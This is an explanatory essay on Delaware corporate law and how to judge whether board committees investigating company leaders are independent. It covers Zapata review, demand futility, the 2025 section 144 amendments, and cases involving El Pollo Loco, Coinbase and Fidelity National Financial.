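# How to judge whether an investigation of an AI company's leaders is independent

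## Who investigates a chief executive, and what Delaware law adds

When someone accuses a chief executive of breaking the law, the company's rules or the duties of the job, the board of directors, which shareholders elect to oversee the business, normally investigates. The board can do the work itself, give it to a few of its members or hire a law firm. It can then clear, discipline, dismiss or sue the executive.

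Directors often owe their seats to the person they have to investigate. The board formally hires and fires the chief executive, but a founder or chief executive often picks the candidates whom shareholders then elect, and some founders hold enough votes to remove directors they dislike. Bringing in new directors does not always solve this. *Diep v. Trimaran Pollo Partners, L.L.C.* (Delaware Supreme Court, 2022) concerned alleged insider trading at the restaurant chain El Pollo Loco. A committee of three directors had to decide whether the company should pursue its largest shareholder, an investment vehicle of the private firm Trimaran Capital. One of Trimaran's founders had recruited two of the three to the board, and had told one of them while recruiting him that "we did nothing illegal", though "the optics did not look good". The court still accepted the committee's independence, over a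 dissent.

Delaware judges have been deciding cases like this for more than four decades. In nearly all of them, a shareholder has sued a company's leaders, and a committee of the company's own directors wants the suit to end.

### Whose claim it is

A corporation is a legal entity separate from its owners, the shareholders (called stockholders in Delaware law). They share in the profits, risk only the money they put in, and leave management to the board. The board appoints officers, such as the chief executive and the chief financial officer, to run the company from day to day.

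Directors and officers owe the corporation fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. Care requires them to inform themselves and act with reasonable attention, and loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own. An executive who trades on inside information, for example, breaches the duty of loyalty.

*Zapata Corp. v. Maldonado* (Rubin 1981) explains that the corporation suffers the loss from such a breach, so the right to sue belongs to the corporation and not to any one shareholder. The board decides whether to sue. In the El Pollo Loco case, the Delaware Supreme Court likened a lawsuit to a fleet of trucks or a factory, because all are company assets that the board manages. This works well enough when the company has a claim against a supplier, but badly when the claim is against the chief executive or the directors themselves.

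Courts dealt with this by creating the derivative suit, a lawsuit that a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors or officers. Any money recovered goes to the company. The shareholder must normally first ask the board to sue, which is called making a demand. A shareholder can go straight to court after showing that the board could not have judged the request impartially, an exception called demand futility. A shareholder who does make a demand concedes that the board is capable of considering it. If the board then refuses, the court will respect the refusal unless the shareholder can raise a reasonable doubt about the board's good faith or its investigation. Shareholders who distrust the board therefore tend to skip the demand and argue futility.

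### Why Delaware

A company can incorporate in any American state, wherever its offices are, and that state's law governs the powers of its directors. According to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Division of Corporations 2025 Annual Report*, Delaware is the legal home of over two-thirds of the Fortune 500 and nearly 70% of companies that listed their shares in the United States. Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are all incorporated there.

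Delaware says companies incorporate there because of its flexible corporate statute and its Court of Chancery, a specialist business court whose rulings are appealed directly to the Delaware Supreme Court. Habit also plays a part, since start-ups that hope for venture capital or a stock-market listing choose the law that investors and their lawyers already know.

Some prominent companies, including Tesla, have left Delaware, and the state has tried to calm talk of an exodus. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported that the Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told a state panel that the unease of early 2025 had "really mellowed out". The figures so far support her. Delaware registered 74,716 new corporations in 2025, up from 58,313 the year before. *More on "DExit"* (2026) describes a dataset by Andrew Verstein of UCLA that also shows a sharp increase relative to other states. Counts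 of new companies are weak evidence of whether the biggest old ones will stay, but for now most investigations of American technology executives still have to take Delaware law into account.

### The Zapata case

*Zapata Corp. v. Maldonado* (1981) is the leading decision on committees that investigate their own colleagues. In that case, the Delaware Supreme Court decided what a company can do about a derivative suit that its board cannot judge impartially.

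In 1970 the board of Zapata Corporation approved a plan that let certain officers and directors buy company shares at $12.15 each, in five instalments ending on July 14, 1974. Shortly before the final date, the board, most of whose members held options, moved it from July 14 to July 2. An announcement of a tender offer, a public bid to buy shares, was about to raise the share price, and option holders would owe tax on the difference between $12.15 and the price on the day they exercised. The price was $18.8125 on July 2 and, according to Rubin, about $24.50 by July 14. Exercising early cut the taxable gain from roughly $12.35 a share to about $6.66. It also cost Zapata a tax deduction equal to the reduction in the insiders' taxable gain.

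William Maldonado, a shareholder, sued ten officers and directors in the Court of Chancery in June 1975. He made no demand on the board because every director was a defendant. He brought a second suit in federal court in New York in 1977, and other shareholders brought a third in Texas.

According to the Delaware Supreme Court, four of the defendants had left the board by June 1979. The remaining directors appointed two new outside directors, then created an "Independent Investigation Committee" of just those two, whose decision would be final and bind the company. In September 1979 the committee concluded that all the suits should end.

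The committee gave twelve reasons for dropping the suit. *Directors' Business Judgment in Terminating Derivative Suits Subject to Judicial Review*, a 1981 case note in the *Washington University Law Quarterly*, reproduces them. Some concerned the merits, because the claims appeared weak and the company had apparently suffered no material injury. At least as many had nothing to do with whether the accusation was true, such as legal costs, lost management time, bad publicity, employee morale and relations with customers and suppliers. A committee like this decides whether suing is good for the company, so a decision to drop a suit does not necessarily clear anyone.

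The courts that received Zapata's motions disagreed. The federal judge in New York let the committee end the case, treating its decision as an ordinary business judgment. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and for the company's benefit, and do not second-guess them. In the Court of Chancery, Zapata argued in *Maldonado v. Flynn* (1980) that a disinterested committee could compel dismissal and that the shareholder had the burden of disproving the committee's independence. Zapata lost. The judge held that the business judgment rule gave directors no power to end a derivative suit, and that the shareholder had an independent right to continue it.

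The Supreme Court rejected both positions. Letting one shareholder always press on would put that person's wishes above the interests of everyone else in the company, while letting a committee always stop the suit would allow directors to escape any derivative action by appointing two new directors. The court did agree with the company that the committee had the power to act. Delaware's statute lets a board delegate its authority to a committee of one or more directors, and the conflicts of the majority do not by themselves prevent disinterested members from acting.

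On the question of trust, the court sided with the shareholder. The committee's members judge people who sit on the same board, and usually the people who put them there. The court wondered, in a line that *Empathic Approaches in Corporate Governance* quotes, whether "there but for the grace of God go I" empathy might influence them. Such empathy can influence even an honest director who is unaware of it. So the court withheld the usual presumption and set a two-step test, now known as Zapata review.

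### The two steps

At step one, the committee must prove that its members were independent, acted in good faith, made a reasonable investigation, and had reasonable bases for their conclusions. Independence means being able to decide on the merits, free of ties or influences that create an unacceptable risk of bias. It requires more than being disinterested, which means having no personal stake in the matter. A director who sold no shares and faces no liability is disinterested, but may still lack independence because of close ties to someone who did sell.

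The committee bears the burden of proof, and the court presumes nothing in its favour. The standard comes from summary judgment, in which a judge decides a case without a trial because the evidence leaves no real dispute about any fact that matters. The committee must show that no such dispute exists about its independence, good faith and work, and the judge resolves any doubt against it.

A committee can end a shareholder's suit that might otherwise have gone to trial. In the El Pollo Loco case, the shareholder, Kevin Diep, argued on appeal that the evidence still conflicted on whether price rises had hurt sales and on what the sellers of the shares knew. The Delaware Supreme Court replied that he had misunderstood the review. The court had to decide whether anyone could reasonably dispute the scope of the committee's investigation or the reasonableness of its conclusions, not whether insider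 trading had occurred. The committee ended the suit even though Diep's claim had already survived a motion to dismiss.

If the committee passes step one, the judge may proceed to step two and use the court's own business judgment to decide whether the suit should end. This step is for cases where the committee has met every formal requirement but the result still violates the spirit of the test, or where dismissal would cut short a grievance that deserves a hearing. The judge can weigh law and public policy as well as the company's interests.

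Step two drew immediate criticism. JLM, in a note in the *Washington University Law Quarterly*, welcomed the court's refusal to give committees unbridled discretion but thought that judges should not make business decisions. Courts had traditionally checked whether directors were honest and left the substance of decisions to them. JLM suggested that shifting the burden of proof to the board might have been enough. At least in El Pollo Loco, the court intruded less than JLM feared. The trial judge asked only whether dismissal fell within the range of outcomes that an independent decision maker could reasonably accept, which is much more deferential than asking what the judge would have done. Appeals courts examine step one afresh but overturn a ruling on step two only for an abuse of discretion.

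Courts in some other states review a committee less closely than Delaware courts do. Under the New York rule, from *Auerbach v. Bennett* (1979), a court may examine the committee's independence, but the business judgment rule shields its deliberations and conclusions. The Nevada Supreme Court chose New York's approach over Delaware's in 2017, in litigation over the television company DISH Network. A company that moves its legal home from Delaware to Nevada therefore reduces how closely a court will review any committee its board appoints.

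When a committee fails at step one, the judge denies its motion and the shareholder's suit continues. In a committee of two, one member's lack of independence is enough for denial. The most recent restatement of these rules is *Adam Grabski ex rel. Coinbase Global, Inc., v. Marc Andreessen, et al* (2026), in which the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to let a committee end a suit against leaders of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Denial does not mean that the defendants did anything wrong. After a committee at the software company Oracle lost its motion in 2003, the defendants later won the case on reasoning that largely tracked the committee's report.

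The court refused to rely on the committee, even though the committee was apparently right, because the judge at step one has not heard witnesses at a trial and does not decide who is right about the underlying events. The court can examine who did the work and how. If those people had reason to favour the accused, outsiders cannot tell whether their conclusion was correct or merely convenient. In a 1985 opinion, which Justice Valihura quoted in her El Pollo Loco dissent, the Court of Chancery observed that no other defendant in American law can get free of a lawsuit merely by appointing a committee to review it. That privilege depends on the committee being independent, and shareholders as well as judges need to be able to see that it is.

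### Three bodies that look alike

News reports use several names for committees that investigate a company's leaders. Bloomberg Law's *El Pollo Loco Beats Derivative Suit Over Insider Trading Probe* (2021) described the committee's work as an "internal investigation". Pappas (2022), *Del. Justices Dig Into El Pollo Loco Special Committee*, used "special committee" in its headline for the same three people. Judges sometimes mix up the terms too. The Coinbase opinion refers at one point to a "special committee member" while discussing the rules for special litigation committees. The difference matters because Zapata review applies only to special litigation committees.

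A **special litigation committee** is a group of directors with the board's full power to investigate a derivative suit and decide whether to continue, settle or end it. Boards usually form one late in the suit. El Pollo Loco's board did so only after the court had found demand futile and refused to dismiss the case. To end the suit, the committee has to ask a judge, and the shareholder's lawyers can first question its members under oath and obtain documents about their ties.

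A **special committee**, in the usual sense, negotiates or approves a deal in which a director, an officer or a controlling shareholder has a conflict, such as a founder buying out the other shareholders. It can be formed without any allegation of wrongdoing. Delaware amended its statute in 2025 to give such deals a safe harbor, meaning protection from certain lawsuits if the company follows a set procedure, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the change on February 27, 2026. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) advises companies to have transactions with controlling shareholders approved by an informed committee of disinterested directors, by disinterested minority shareholders, or by both. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) predicts that the ruling will calm several years of upheaval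 over how courts review conflicted deals. The safe harbor covers only transactions, so qualifying for it doesn't show that a board has investigated its chief executive properly.

An **internal investigation** is any inquiry that a company commissions into its own people, with or without a lawsuit. Accusations against a chief executive usually lead to one first. The review that OpenAI's board commissioned after Sam Altman's dismissal and return in 2023 was an internal investigation. The board chooses the investigators, sets their questions and decides how much of the findings to publish. Normally no opposing lawyer has a right to see the investigators' emails. No judge rules on their independence unless a later lawsuit raises it, so the company may never have to answer for any bias to someone with the power to act on it.

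Much of the reasoning in *Zapata* still applies when a board investigates its chief executive internally. Directors who judge a colleague feel the same loyalties whether or not a shareholder has sued, and the public, like a judge, has little means of checking their conclusion. Other parts apply poorly, because a special litigation committee decides whether a lawsuit serves the company, while the board has to decide what happened and whether the chief executive should stay. *Zapata* review also depends on an opposing party who finds the ties the committee left out, and on a judge who can reject the committee's recommendation. It is therefore unclear how far a test built for special litigation committees can help anyone decide whether to believe an internal investigation that no court will review.

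## Which independence test applies, and who has to prove it

A director can count as independent for one legal purpose and not for another. Companies use the stock exchanges' definition when they tell investors that most of the board is independent. Delaware judges accept a director's independence more readily when a shareholder wants to sue on the company's behalf without the board's consent than when a special litigation committee wants to end such a suit. Since March 2025, section 144(d)(2) of Delaware's corporation law has also given directors of listed companies extra protection when someone challenges their independence.

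Delaware judges ask much the same question about independence in demand-futility cases as they do when reviewing a special litigation committee. Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Analyzes SLC Independence* (2022) reports that when the court accepted the El Pollo Loco committee, the majority considered whether a member's ties would make her more willing to risk her reputation than her relationship with the defendant. The results differ mainly because of the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

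### What stock exchanges count as independent

The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. A director automatically fails the independence test if she worked for the company in the past three years, if a close relative was one of its executive officers in that time, or if the company paid her more than $120,000 in any twelve months of that period, not counting board fees. Other limits cover ties to the company's auditor and large payments between the company and the director's employer. Even if none of these rules excludes her, the board must still conclude that no other tie to the company compromises her independence.

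The board applies the stock exchange's independence test to its own members, and nobody argues the other side. That is reasonable for a rule meant to give investors a quick, consistent check across thousands of companies, but the test reveals much less about whether a director can investigate the chief executive impartially. The exchanges mostly look for ties to the company, so a director who has taken holidays with the chief executive for twenty years, or whose start-up the chief executive personally funded, can still pass. When a company announces that "independent directors" will handle an accusation, it may mean only that they passed the exchange's test.

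A company in which one holder has more than half the votes can opt out of the majority requirement. The law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2025) gives this exemption as an example of why shareholders can sometimes take control of a derivative claim from the board.

### Demand futility and Zapata review

In a demand-futility dispute, the judge presumes that each director is independent, and the shareholder has to overcome that presumption. The current test comes from a 2021 case involving Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, in which the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the suit. The judge applies the test to each director separately. A director cannot fairly consider a demand if she gained a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct, faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lacks independence from someone in either position. If that describes at least half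 the board, the shareholder can sue without first asking the board to.

The shareholder has to state specific facts about each director in the complaint, normally before gaining any right to question the directors under oath. If a tie looks worrying but the shareholder cannot establish how much it matters to the director, the director passes the independence test.

The same gap in the evidence counts against her under Zapata review, where the committee has the burden of proof. Baker Botts' *Delaware Ruling Provides Guidance in Derivative Litigation, Underscores Texas Procedural Differences* draws this contrast from the Coinbase case, in which the committee failed because of one member's accumulated professional and financial ties to a defendant and related investment firms. The judge did not question the committee's good faith or the thoroughness of its work. According to Financier Worldwide's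 *Special litigation committees* (2026), the judge also gave no weight to the member's testimony that he would sue the defendants without hesitation.

The stricter treatment of committees makes sense because a successful committee ends a suit that a judge has already let go forward. By contrast, a finding that demand was not futile leaves the decision about suing with the whole board, where the law normally puts it.

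### The presumption in section 144(d)(2)

Delaware enacted Senate Bill 21 on March 25, 2025. According to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026), many people saw it as an attempt to win back companies considering a move to another state. Most of its changes to section 144 concern the safe harbor for conflicted deals, but subsection (d)(2) concerns directors.

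Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a director of a company with exchange-listed shares is presumed to be a "disinterested director" in any act or transaction to which she is not a party, once the board has determined that she meets the exchange's criteria for director independence. This presumption is "heightened and may only be rebutted by substantial and particularized facts" showing that she has a "material interest" in the transaction, or a "material relationship" with someone who does.

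The statute uses "disinterested" more broadly than Delaware judges usually do, covering both a director's own stake and her ties to other people. A material relationship can be "familial, financial, professional, employment, or other" if it "would reasonably be expected to impair the objectivity of the director's judgment". Under paragraph (d)(3), the fact that an interested person nominated or voted for the director is not by itself evidence against her.

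Under the provision, a board's finding that a director is independent of the company also makes it harder to challenge the director's independence from its executives. Suppose a chief executive owns 3% of the shares. The board checks each director's independence from the company under the exchange's rules, but never has to apply those rules to the director's ties to the chief executive. A shareholder who later argues that a director is too close to the chief executive still has to overcome the heightened presumption. The board must run a separate check only if the interested person is a controlling shareholder, in which case it applies the exchange's criteria as though that person were the company. Directors of private companies get only the ordinary presumption.

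In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC*, decided in February 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the amendments, as Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) reports. Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* sets out the two constitutional questions, which were whether the safe harbors unlawfully stripped the Court of Chancery of its power to give equitable relief and whether the legislature unlawfully wiped out existing shareholder claims. The court answered no to both. The ruling settled that the legislature could pass the amendments but left the meaning of (d)(2) to later cases.

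### Ayers v. Foley

Vice Chancellor Lori Will of the Delaware Court of Chancery was the first judge to interpret the provision, in *Ayers v. Foley* (June 15, 2026). Patrick Ayers, a shareholder in the title insurer Fidelity National Financial, sued over a share grant to its founder and chairman, William Foley, who owned less than 4% of the company. Foley asked for $60 million, and the board's compensation committee negotiated him down to $50 million. It made the grant conditional on approval by a separate committee, which obtained its own advice and approved the grant two weeks later.

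The board had eleven members, so Ayers had to show that at least six could not judge a demand impartially. Foley was one of the six. Ayers conceded that five others were independent of Foley, so he had to disqualify all five remaining members.

Will first considered whether (d)(2) applied at all, since demand futility falls under Rule 23.1, a court rule that section 144 does not mention. She noted that the legislature had expressly limited the reach of other parts of section 144, including its definitions, but not of (d)(2). She took the omission as deliberate and held that the presumption applies to demand futility too. Gibson Dunn's *In a Decision of First Impression, the Court of Chancery Applies Amended* (2026) describes a further reason. Derivative complaints normally face a stricter standard than ordinary ones, and confining the presumption to section 144 would have reversed that on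 the question of directors' interests.

She then had to decide how "substantial and particularized facts" differed from the specific facts shareholders already had to plead, and held that the facts must also be "significant enough to evidence a disabling conflict". A judge still considers a director's ties together (Duane Morris, *Court of Chancery Provides First Interpretation of DGCL Section 144(d)(2)*), but many trivial ties do not amount to a serious one.

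The directors had sat with Foley on the boards of companies affiliated with him and had earned fees there over a decade. Some had also invested with him in professional sports teams, including, according to Sidley's *Heightened Means Heightened*, the Vegas Golden Knights. Ayers argued that a share in a sports team was a rare and prestigious opportunity, but Will saw no legal difference between a team and any other private investment. She found that Ayers had not shown that the fees mattered to the directors personally, or that Foley could take anything valuable from them. Three of the five directors passed the independence test, which was enough to defeat the claim about the grant. A separate claim about the directors' own pay went ahead against those who had approved it.

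Will (2026) used the presumption again on August 26 in *Dodiya v. Franklin*, a suit over the sale of the sweetener maker Whole Earth Brands. One director, Ira Lamel, had spent more than a decade as finance chief of a company led by Irwin Simon, Whole Earth's executive chairman, and had earned at least $12 million there. Simon stood to receive $1.4 million under a consulting agreement tied to the sale. But Lamel's work for Simon had ended in 2014, ten years before the merger, and Will called the facts "particularized, but insubstantial".

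She added that Delaware courts had long found past business relationships and overlapping board seats insufficient, even without the new presumption. Neither ruling clearly involves a director who would have failed the old test and passed the new one, so it is still hard to tell how many results the word "heightened" will change.

Disinterested directors can still handle a conflict badly. Whole Earth's chief executive had secretly passed confidential information to his father's company, which later bid for Whole Earth. The board put him on leave after he refused to sign a confidentiality undertaking, but then sent him sensitive material again. Will found that most of the directors were disinterested, but she thought it reasonably conceivable that the board had been grossly negligent, so she denied the deal the safe harbor at that stage.

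### Whether the presumption covers special litigation committees

This question is unsettled. Section 144 does not mention *Zapata* review or special litigation committees, and *Ayers* did not concern either. The Coinbase ruling does not settle it either, because the amendments do not apply to suits filed on or before February 17, 2025, and the Coinbase shareholder sued in April 2023.

The best argument for including committees is Will's reasoning. If the legislature did not limit (d)(2), the presumption could apply wherever a judge has to assess a director's independence. Horvath, Siegel and Wang argue in *First Court of Chancery Decision Interpreting New DGCL Amendments Provides Greater Certainty* that the presumption should apply well beyond section 144 and Rule 23.1. Simmerman, Sorrels and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144 and Applies Heightened Presumption*,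 read the ruling as covering independence determinations under Delaware law generally.

Ervine (2026), in *Delaware Chancery Interprets New Section 144's Presumption of Disinterestedness*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton has raised the broader possibility that all of section 144's procedures might apply to a board's decision about whether to sue. Lipton considers this a board decision like any other and sees no reason why the procedures that earn a court's deference should differ between a contract and a lawsuit. If all the procedures did apply, two disinterested directors might be able to end a suit by acting in good faith and without gross negligence, and the judge might lose the second step of Zapata review. No court has adopted this reading.

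There is a good argument against applying (d)(2) under Zapata review. Delaware judges already presumed directors independent in demand-futility cases, so in *Ayers* the statute strengthened an existing presumption. Zapata review has no such presumption, so applying (d)(2) there would move the burden from the committee to the shareholder. It would be odd for the legislature to reverse a 1981 Delaware Supreme Court rule without mentioning it. *Ayers* is also a trial-court ruling, which does not bind the Supreme Court.

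A board that appoints a committee now should assume that it will have to prove each member's independence, because it could lose the whole investigation if it relies on the presumption and the presumption turns out not to apply. The board loses little by choosing members carefully, even if the presumption does apply.

### Predictability and weaker review

Supporters of Senate Bill 21 wanted companies to know in advance whether a court would respect a decision. Klehr Harrison describes a period of uncertainty after rulings such as *In re Match Group*, which had widened the range of controlling-shareholder deals that judges examined closely for fairness. Horvath and colleagues hope the new presumption will discourage petty challenges to directors with incidental ties. Experienced directors tend to know one another, and a rule that disqualified everyone who had once served on a board with the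 chief executive would leave few people to choose from.

This argument is stronger for deals than for investigations. A company planning a merger needs to know the rules before it signs, but a board choosing investigators already knows who the subject is and can leave out anyone with ties to him or recruit someone new.

Neff, Gerber and colleagues recall in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments* that opponents called the legislation unconstitutional and contrary to Delaware law. *Rutledge* settled the constitutional objection, but not the worry that review has become weaker. Law firms that welcome the changes also say challenges have become harder. Bouchard, Darby and colleagues conclude in *Delaware's First Read on the DGCL Section 144 Safe Harbor* that the statute has materially raised the bar for challenging a listed company's directors,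 and Sidley expects shareholders to struggle to disqualify a majority of the board. The board also triggers the protection itself by certifying that its own members are independent.

Senate Bill 21 also narrowed the demands that shareholders can make for a company's books and records (Debevoise & Plimpton, *Special Committee Report Issue 11*, 2026). Seetal Dodiya, who brought the Whole Earth case, made her demand in July 2024, before the change. Even then, she had to go to trial to get documents about 18 committee meetings for which the company had no minutes. A shareholder in her position today needs stronger facts to challenge a director and has a narrower right to look for them.

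### Other states

Most American courts have adopted Delaware's approach to special litigation committees, according to Financier Worldwide, but New York's *Auerbach* rule lacks its second step. A New York judge can check the committee's methods as well as its independence, but a judge who is satisfied on both must accept the committee's conclusion even if it seems wrong. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the committee is independent.

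In Indiana, the shareholder must prove that a committee is not independent. In *Velox Express, Inc. v. Waltz* (2026), Brent Waltz, a former state senator, brought claims against the delivery company Velox Express. Velox said that some of the claims belonged to the company. According to The Indiana Lawyer's *Indiana appeals court rules against former state Sen. Brent Waltz*, Velox set up a committee, which concluded that pursuing those claims was not in the company's interest. Waltz objected that two members were "longtime friends". The Indiana Court of Appeals presumed that the committee was independent and held that friendship alone did not prove otherwise.

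Indiana does protect committees from the board in another way. Under the text in CounselStack's *Indiana Statutes*, the board cannot direct, control or terminate the committee, and the remaining members can fill a vacancy themselves. These rules stop a board from dissolving a committee that seems likely to reach an unwelcome conclusion, but they don't address members who already favoured the subject when the board chose them.

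In Texas, shareholders must always make a written demand before filing a derivative suit, even if they think it would be futile. The company can then ask a court to rule on whether the directors who will consider the demand are independent. The court must hold a hearing within 45 days and rule within 75, and its ruling is binding unless new facts prove it wrong.

Baker Botts points out that an early ruling on independence could have helped Coinbase, which moved its legal home to Texas in late 2025. Its committee investigated for ten months, interviewed 21 witnesses and wrote a 332-page report before the court found that one member's independence was in doubt. An early ruling would have let the board replace him before the investigation began. But it also gives a shareholder much less time to find ties that the directors have not disclosed, and the exception for new facts helps only if someone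 keeps looking after the court has ruled. A company investigating its chief executive could adopt the useful part of the Texas procedure by asking an outsider to check the members' ties before the work begins.

### One director, four tests

In this example, shareholders accuse the chief executive of a Nasdaq-listed Delaware company of selling shares on inside information. He owns 3% of the company. One director sold no shares, has never worked for the company and earns ordinary board fees. Twelve years ago the chief executive put his own money into her start-up, which made her career. They have since invested together in three private companies, and he proposed her for the board. The table gives the likely result under each test, though a real case would depend heavily on evidence of how much these ties still matter to her.

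| Test | Who has to prove what | How her ties count | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-exchange rules | The board decides, and nobody argues the other side | Her ties are to the chief executive personally and do not run through the company | Passes |
| Demand futility with the ordinary presumption, as at a private company | The shareholder must plead specific facts that raise a reasonable doubt | The start-up money might raise a doubt if the complaint shows what it did for her career; the nomination and shared investments alone would not | Could go either way |
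| Demand futility with the section 144(d)(2) presumption, as in a new suit against this company | The shareholder must plead facts that are both specific and substantial | The start-up money is old, and the shared investments count for little unless they are important to her | Probably passes |
| Zapata review, if the section 144(d)(2) presumption does not apply | The committee must show that there is no real dispute about her independence | The judge weighs all the ties together and resolves doubts against the committee | Probably fails |

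## Checking financial and career ties

A board may have to prove to a judge that its investigators are independent, so it should look for their ties before it appoints them. The shareholder's lawyers will look afterwards. Structural ties, meaning links through money, employment, appointment or business dealings, usually leave written traces, and a board can search for them in four steps:

1. List every subject, and every company, fund or person that gained from the conduct in question.
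2. List each candidate's jobs, investments, co-investments, fees and board seats, past and present, together with the events that made the candidate's career or fortune. Mark every entry that involves a name from the first list.
3. Judge how much each marked tie matters to that particular candidate.
4. Judge the ties together.

Coinbase's committee lost its motion because of one member's structural ties. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Delaware Court of Chancery examined those ties in her ruling of January 30, 2026, and a board can use her reasoning to guide each step of its own check.

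### Who sold, and who gained

Coinbase went public on April 14, 2021 through a direct listing, in which existing shareholders sell to the public and the company issues no new shares. Directors and officers sold about $2.9 billion of stock. They had not agreed to a lock-up, a period after a listing when insiders may not sell. A month later Coinbase announced disappointing earnings and a plan to borrow money, and its share price fell sharply. By selling before the drop, they avoided losses of about $1.09 billion. Adam Grabski, who had bought shares on the first day, sued them on the company's behalf, alleging that they had traded on confidential information.

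Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, sold $291.8 million of shares, according to the complaint that Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Coinbase Directors Face Insider Suit for Now* (2026) cites. But a list of only the people accused would have missed one of the main beneficiaries, Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm that invests in young companies. Marc Andreessen, a Coinbase director, co-founded the firm and held his Coinbase interest through it. The firm led a $25 million funding round for Coinbase in 2013 and invested in every significant round after that. It sold more than $118.7 million of stock in Coinbase's listing, its largest exit ever.

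Among the other defendants, the directors Kathryn Haun and Fred Ehrsam each had an affiliated firm, and Surojit Chatterjee, an officer, had founded a start-up. A board should list such businesses even if they gained nothing from the sales, because the subject of an investigation could use them to reward a friendly investigator or shut out an unfriendly one.

### Gokul Rajaram's ties to Andreessen

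Eight days after McCormick refused to dismiss the suit, the board appointed a committee of two directors, Kelly Kramer and Gokul Rajaram. Neither had sold shares in the listing, so both were disinterested. Rajaram had been an executive at Google and Facebook and invested his own money in start-ups. His ties to Andreessen began in 2007.

| When | Tie | What it meant for Rajaram |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Andreessen put about $200,000 into Rajaram's start-up, Chai Labs, roughly 16% of the money it raised then, and the start-up listed him on its three-person advisory board | Chai Labs used Andreessen's name to attract staff and investors |
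| 2010 | Rajaram invested in a fund affiliated with Andreessen | A stake in the fund's results |
| 2010 | Facebook, with Andreessen on its board, bought Chai Labs for about $10 million, mainly to hire its people | The proceeds made up nearly half his net worth at the time |
| After 2010 | Rajaram held senior advertising engineering jobs at Facebook for years | Andreessen sat on his employer's board |
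| From 2019 | Rajaram joined at least 50 funding rounds alongside Andreessen Horowitz, mostly through his fund, Firebolt Ventures | Holdings that he thought could be worth $2 million to $4 million |
| 2020 to 2023 | Andreessen put $850,000 into Firebolt | Money for the fund, and a famous name on its website |
| During the inquiry | Rajaram and the Andreessen Horowitz team exchanged hundreds of emails, including dozens of referrals | A chance of places in future rounds |

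Andreessen Horowitz led all but one of Firebolt's 50 rounds. According to PitchBook, which tracks private investments, Rajaram was in the top 1% of the most frequent investors in rounds led by the firm, though McCormick acknowledged that the data might be incomplete. Firebolt's website listed Andreessen and another partner at his firm among eleven investors who could help it find deals.

The emails are the most damaging item because Rajaram wrote them while deciding whether Coinbase should sue Andreessen. After one of his referrals, the firm's team called him "our MVP!!!!" In another exchange, he asked them to keep him in mind for "value-added angel investors in your investments". The committee said that many of the emails were cut-and-paste introductions he sent to numerous venture firms, but he admitted hoping the relationship would help his own investing.

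McCormick cites the committee's own report for the 2007 investment, the 2010 fund and the $850,000. For most of the rest, she relies on testimony and documents that came out during the dispute over the committee's motion. A board that asks a candidate only about direct payments from a subject will find the $850,000 but miss the 50 rounds. Boards should also warn candidates that outsiders may read their answers. Bloomberg Tax's *Coinbase Told to Disclose Depositions From Insider Trading Case* (2026) reports that on February 11 McCormick ordered the committee to release the transcript of Rajaram's deposition, his questioning under oath, and rejected the argument that publicity would make witnesses less forthcoming.

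### How much a tie matters

A tie is material if it is large enough that it could affect the candidate's decision. The same fee could be trivial to one director and half of another's income, so a board can't set one dollar limit for everyone. It needs to know how the amount compares with the candidate's income and wealth, and whether the leader under investigation could take the benefit away.

The shareholder in *Ayers v. Foley* had little of this information. According to Gibson Dunn, the company's proxy statement described the directors' interest in William Foley's sports teams as a "small non-voting minority interest". The complaint did not give the terms of the investments, the voting rights or how much money the directors had at risk. One director worked for a firm that did business with Foley's companies, and another held a partnership interest in an entity Foley chaired, but the complaint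 also lacked the detail needed for these ties to disqualify anyone. A board can ask its own candidates for these details, since a committee under Zapata review is at a disadvantage if it can't provide them.

Career ties are harder to measure, because a mentor or backer may have provided jobs and reputation as well as money. *Independence Issues in the Entrepreneurial Ecosystem* (Emeritz, 2017) describes a case about the radio company Sirius XM. Over about two decades, a director named Vogel had held executive jobs or board seats at many companies in which the investor John Malone owned significant stakes. Malone had allegedly chosen him for several of those posts. The judge inferred that Vogel depended on Malone's goodwill, and doubted that he was independent of Malone.

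In the Whole Earth case, by contrast, Ira Lamel's lucrative job under Irwin Simon had ended ten years before the disputed sale. An old tie matters less mainly when no newer tie has replaced it. Andreessen's 2007 investment might have mattered little if the two men had then stopped doing business together, but they continued until the inquiry and during it.

### The committee's replies

The committee offered several reasons to disregard Rajaram's ties, and McCormick accepted none of them.

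The committee's best argument was that Rajaram was worth about $400 million, so it was unreasonable to suppose that he would sacrifice his reputation over referrals and small investments. McCormick cited an older ruling that it would be naive to call $3.3 million immaterial as a matter of law, and she found it hard to treat $2 million to $4 million differently. This is the weakest part of her reasoning, because the sum was between 0.5% and 1% of his fortune, and a test that depends on the person should take that seriously.

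The relationship also offered access to new investments, which the value of his existing holdings doesn't measure. Rajaram testified that the large funds that lead rounds often invite smaller funds and angels to fill them. Someone who invests in start-ups for a living needs those invitations and can't get them with money alone. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen’s Big Law Ties May Haunt Coinbase Case* (2025) quotes a brief in which Grabski's lawyers made this point, calling "deal flow", the supply of investment opportunities, the industry's common currency. McCormick also drew on the 2003 Oracle decision, in which a court rejected a committee of two tenured professors even though their livelihoods were never at risk.

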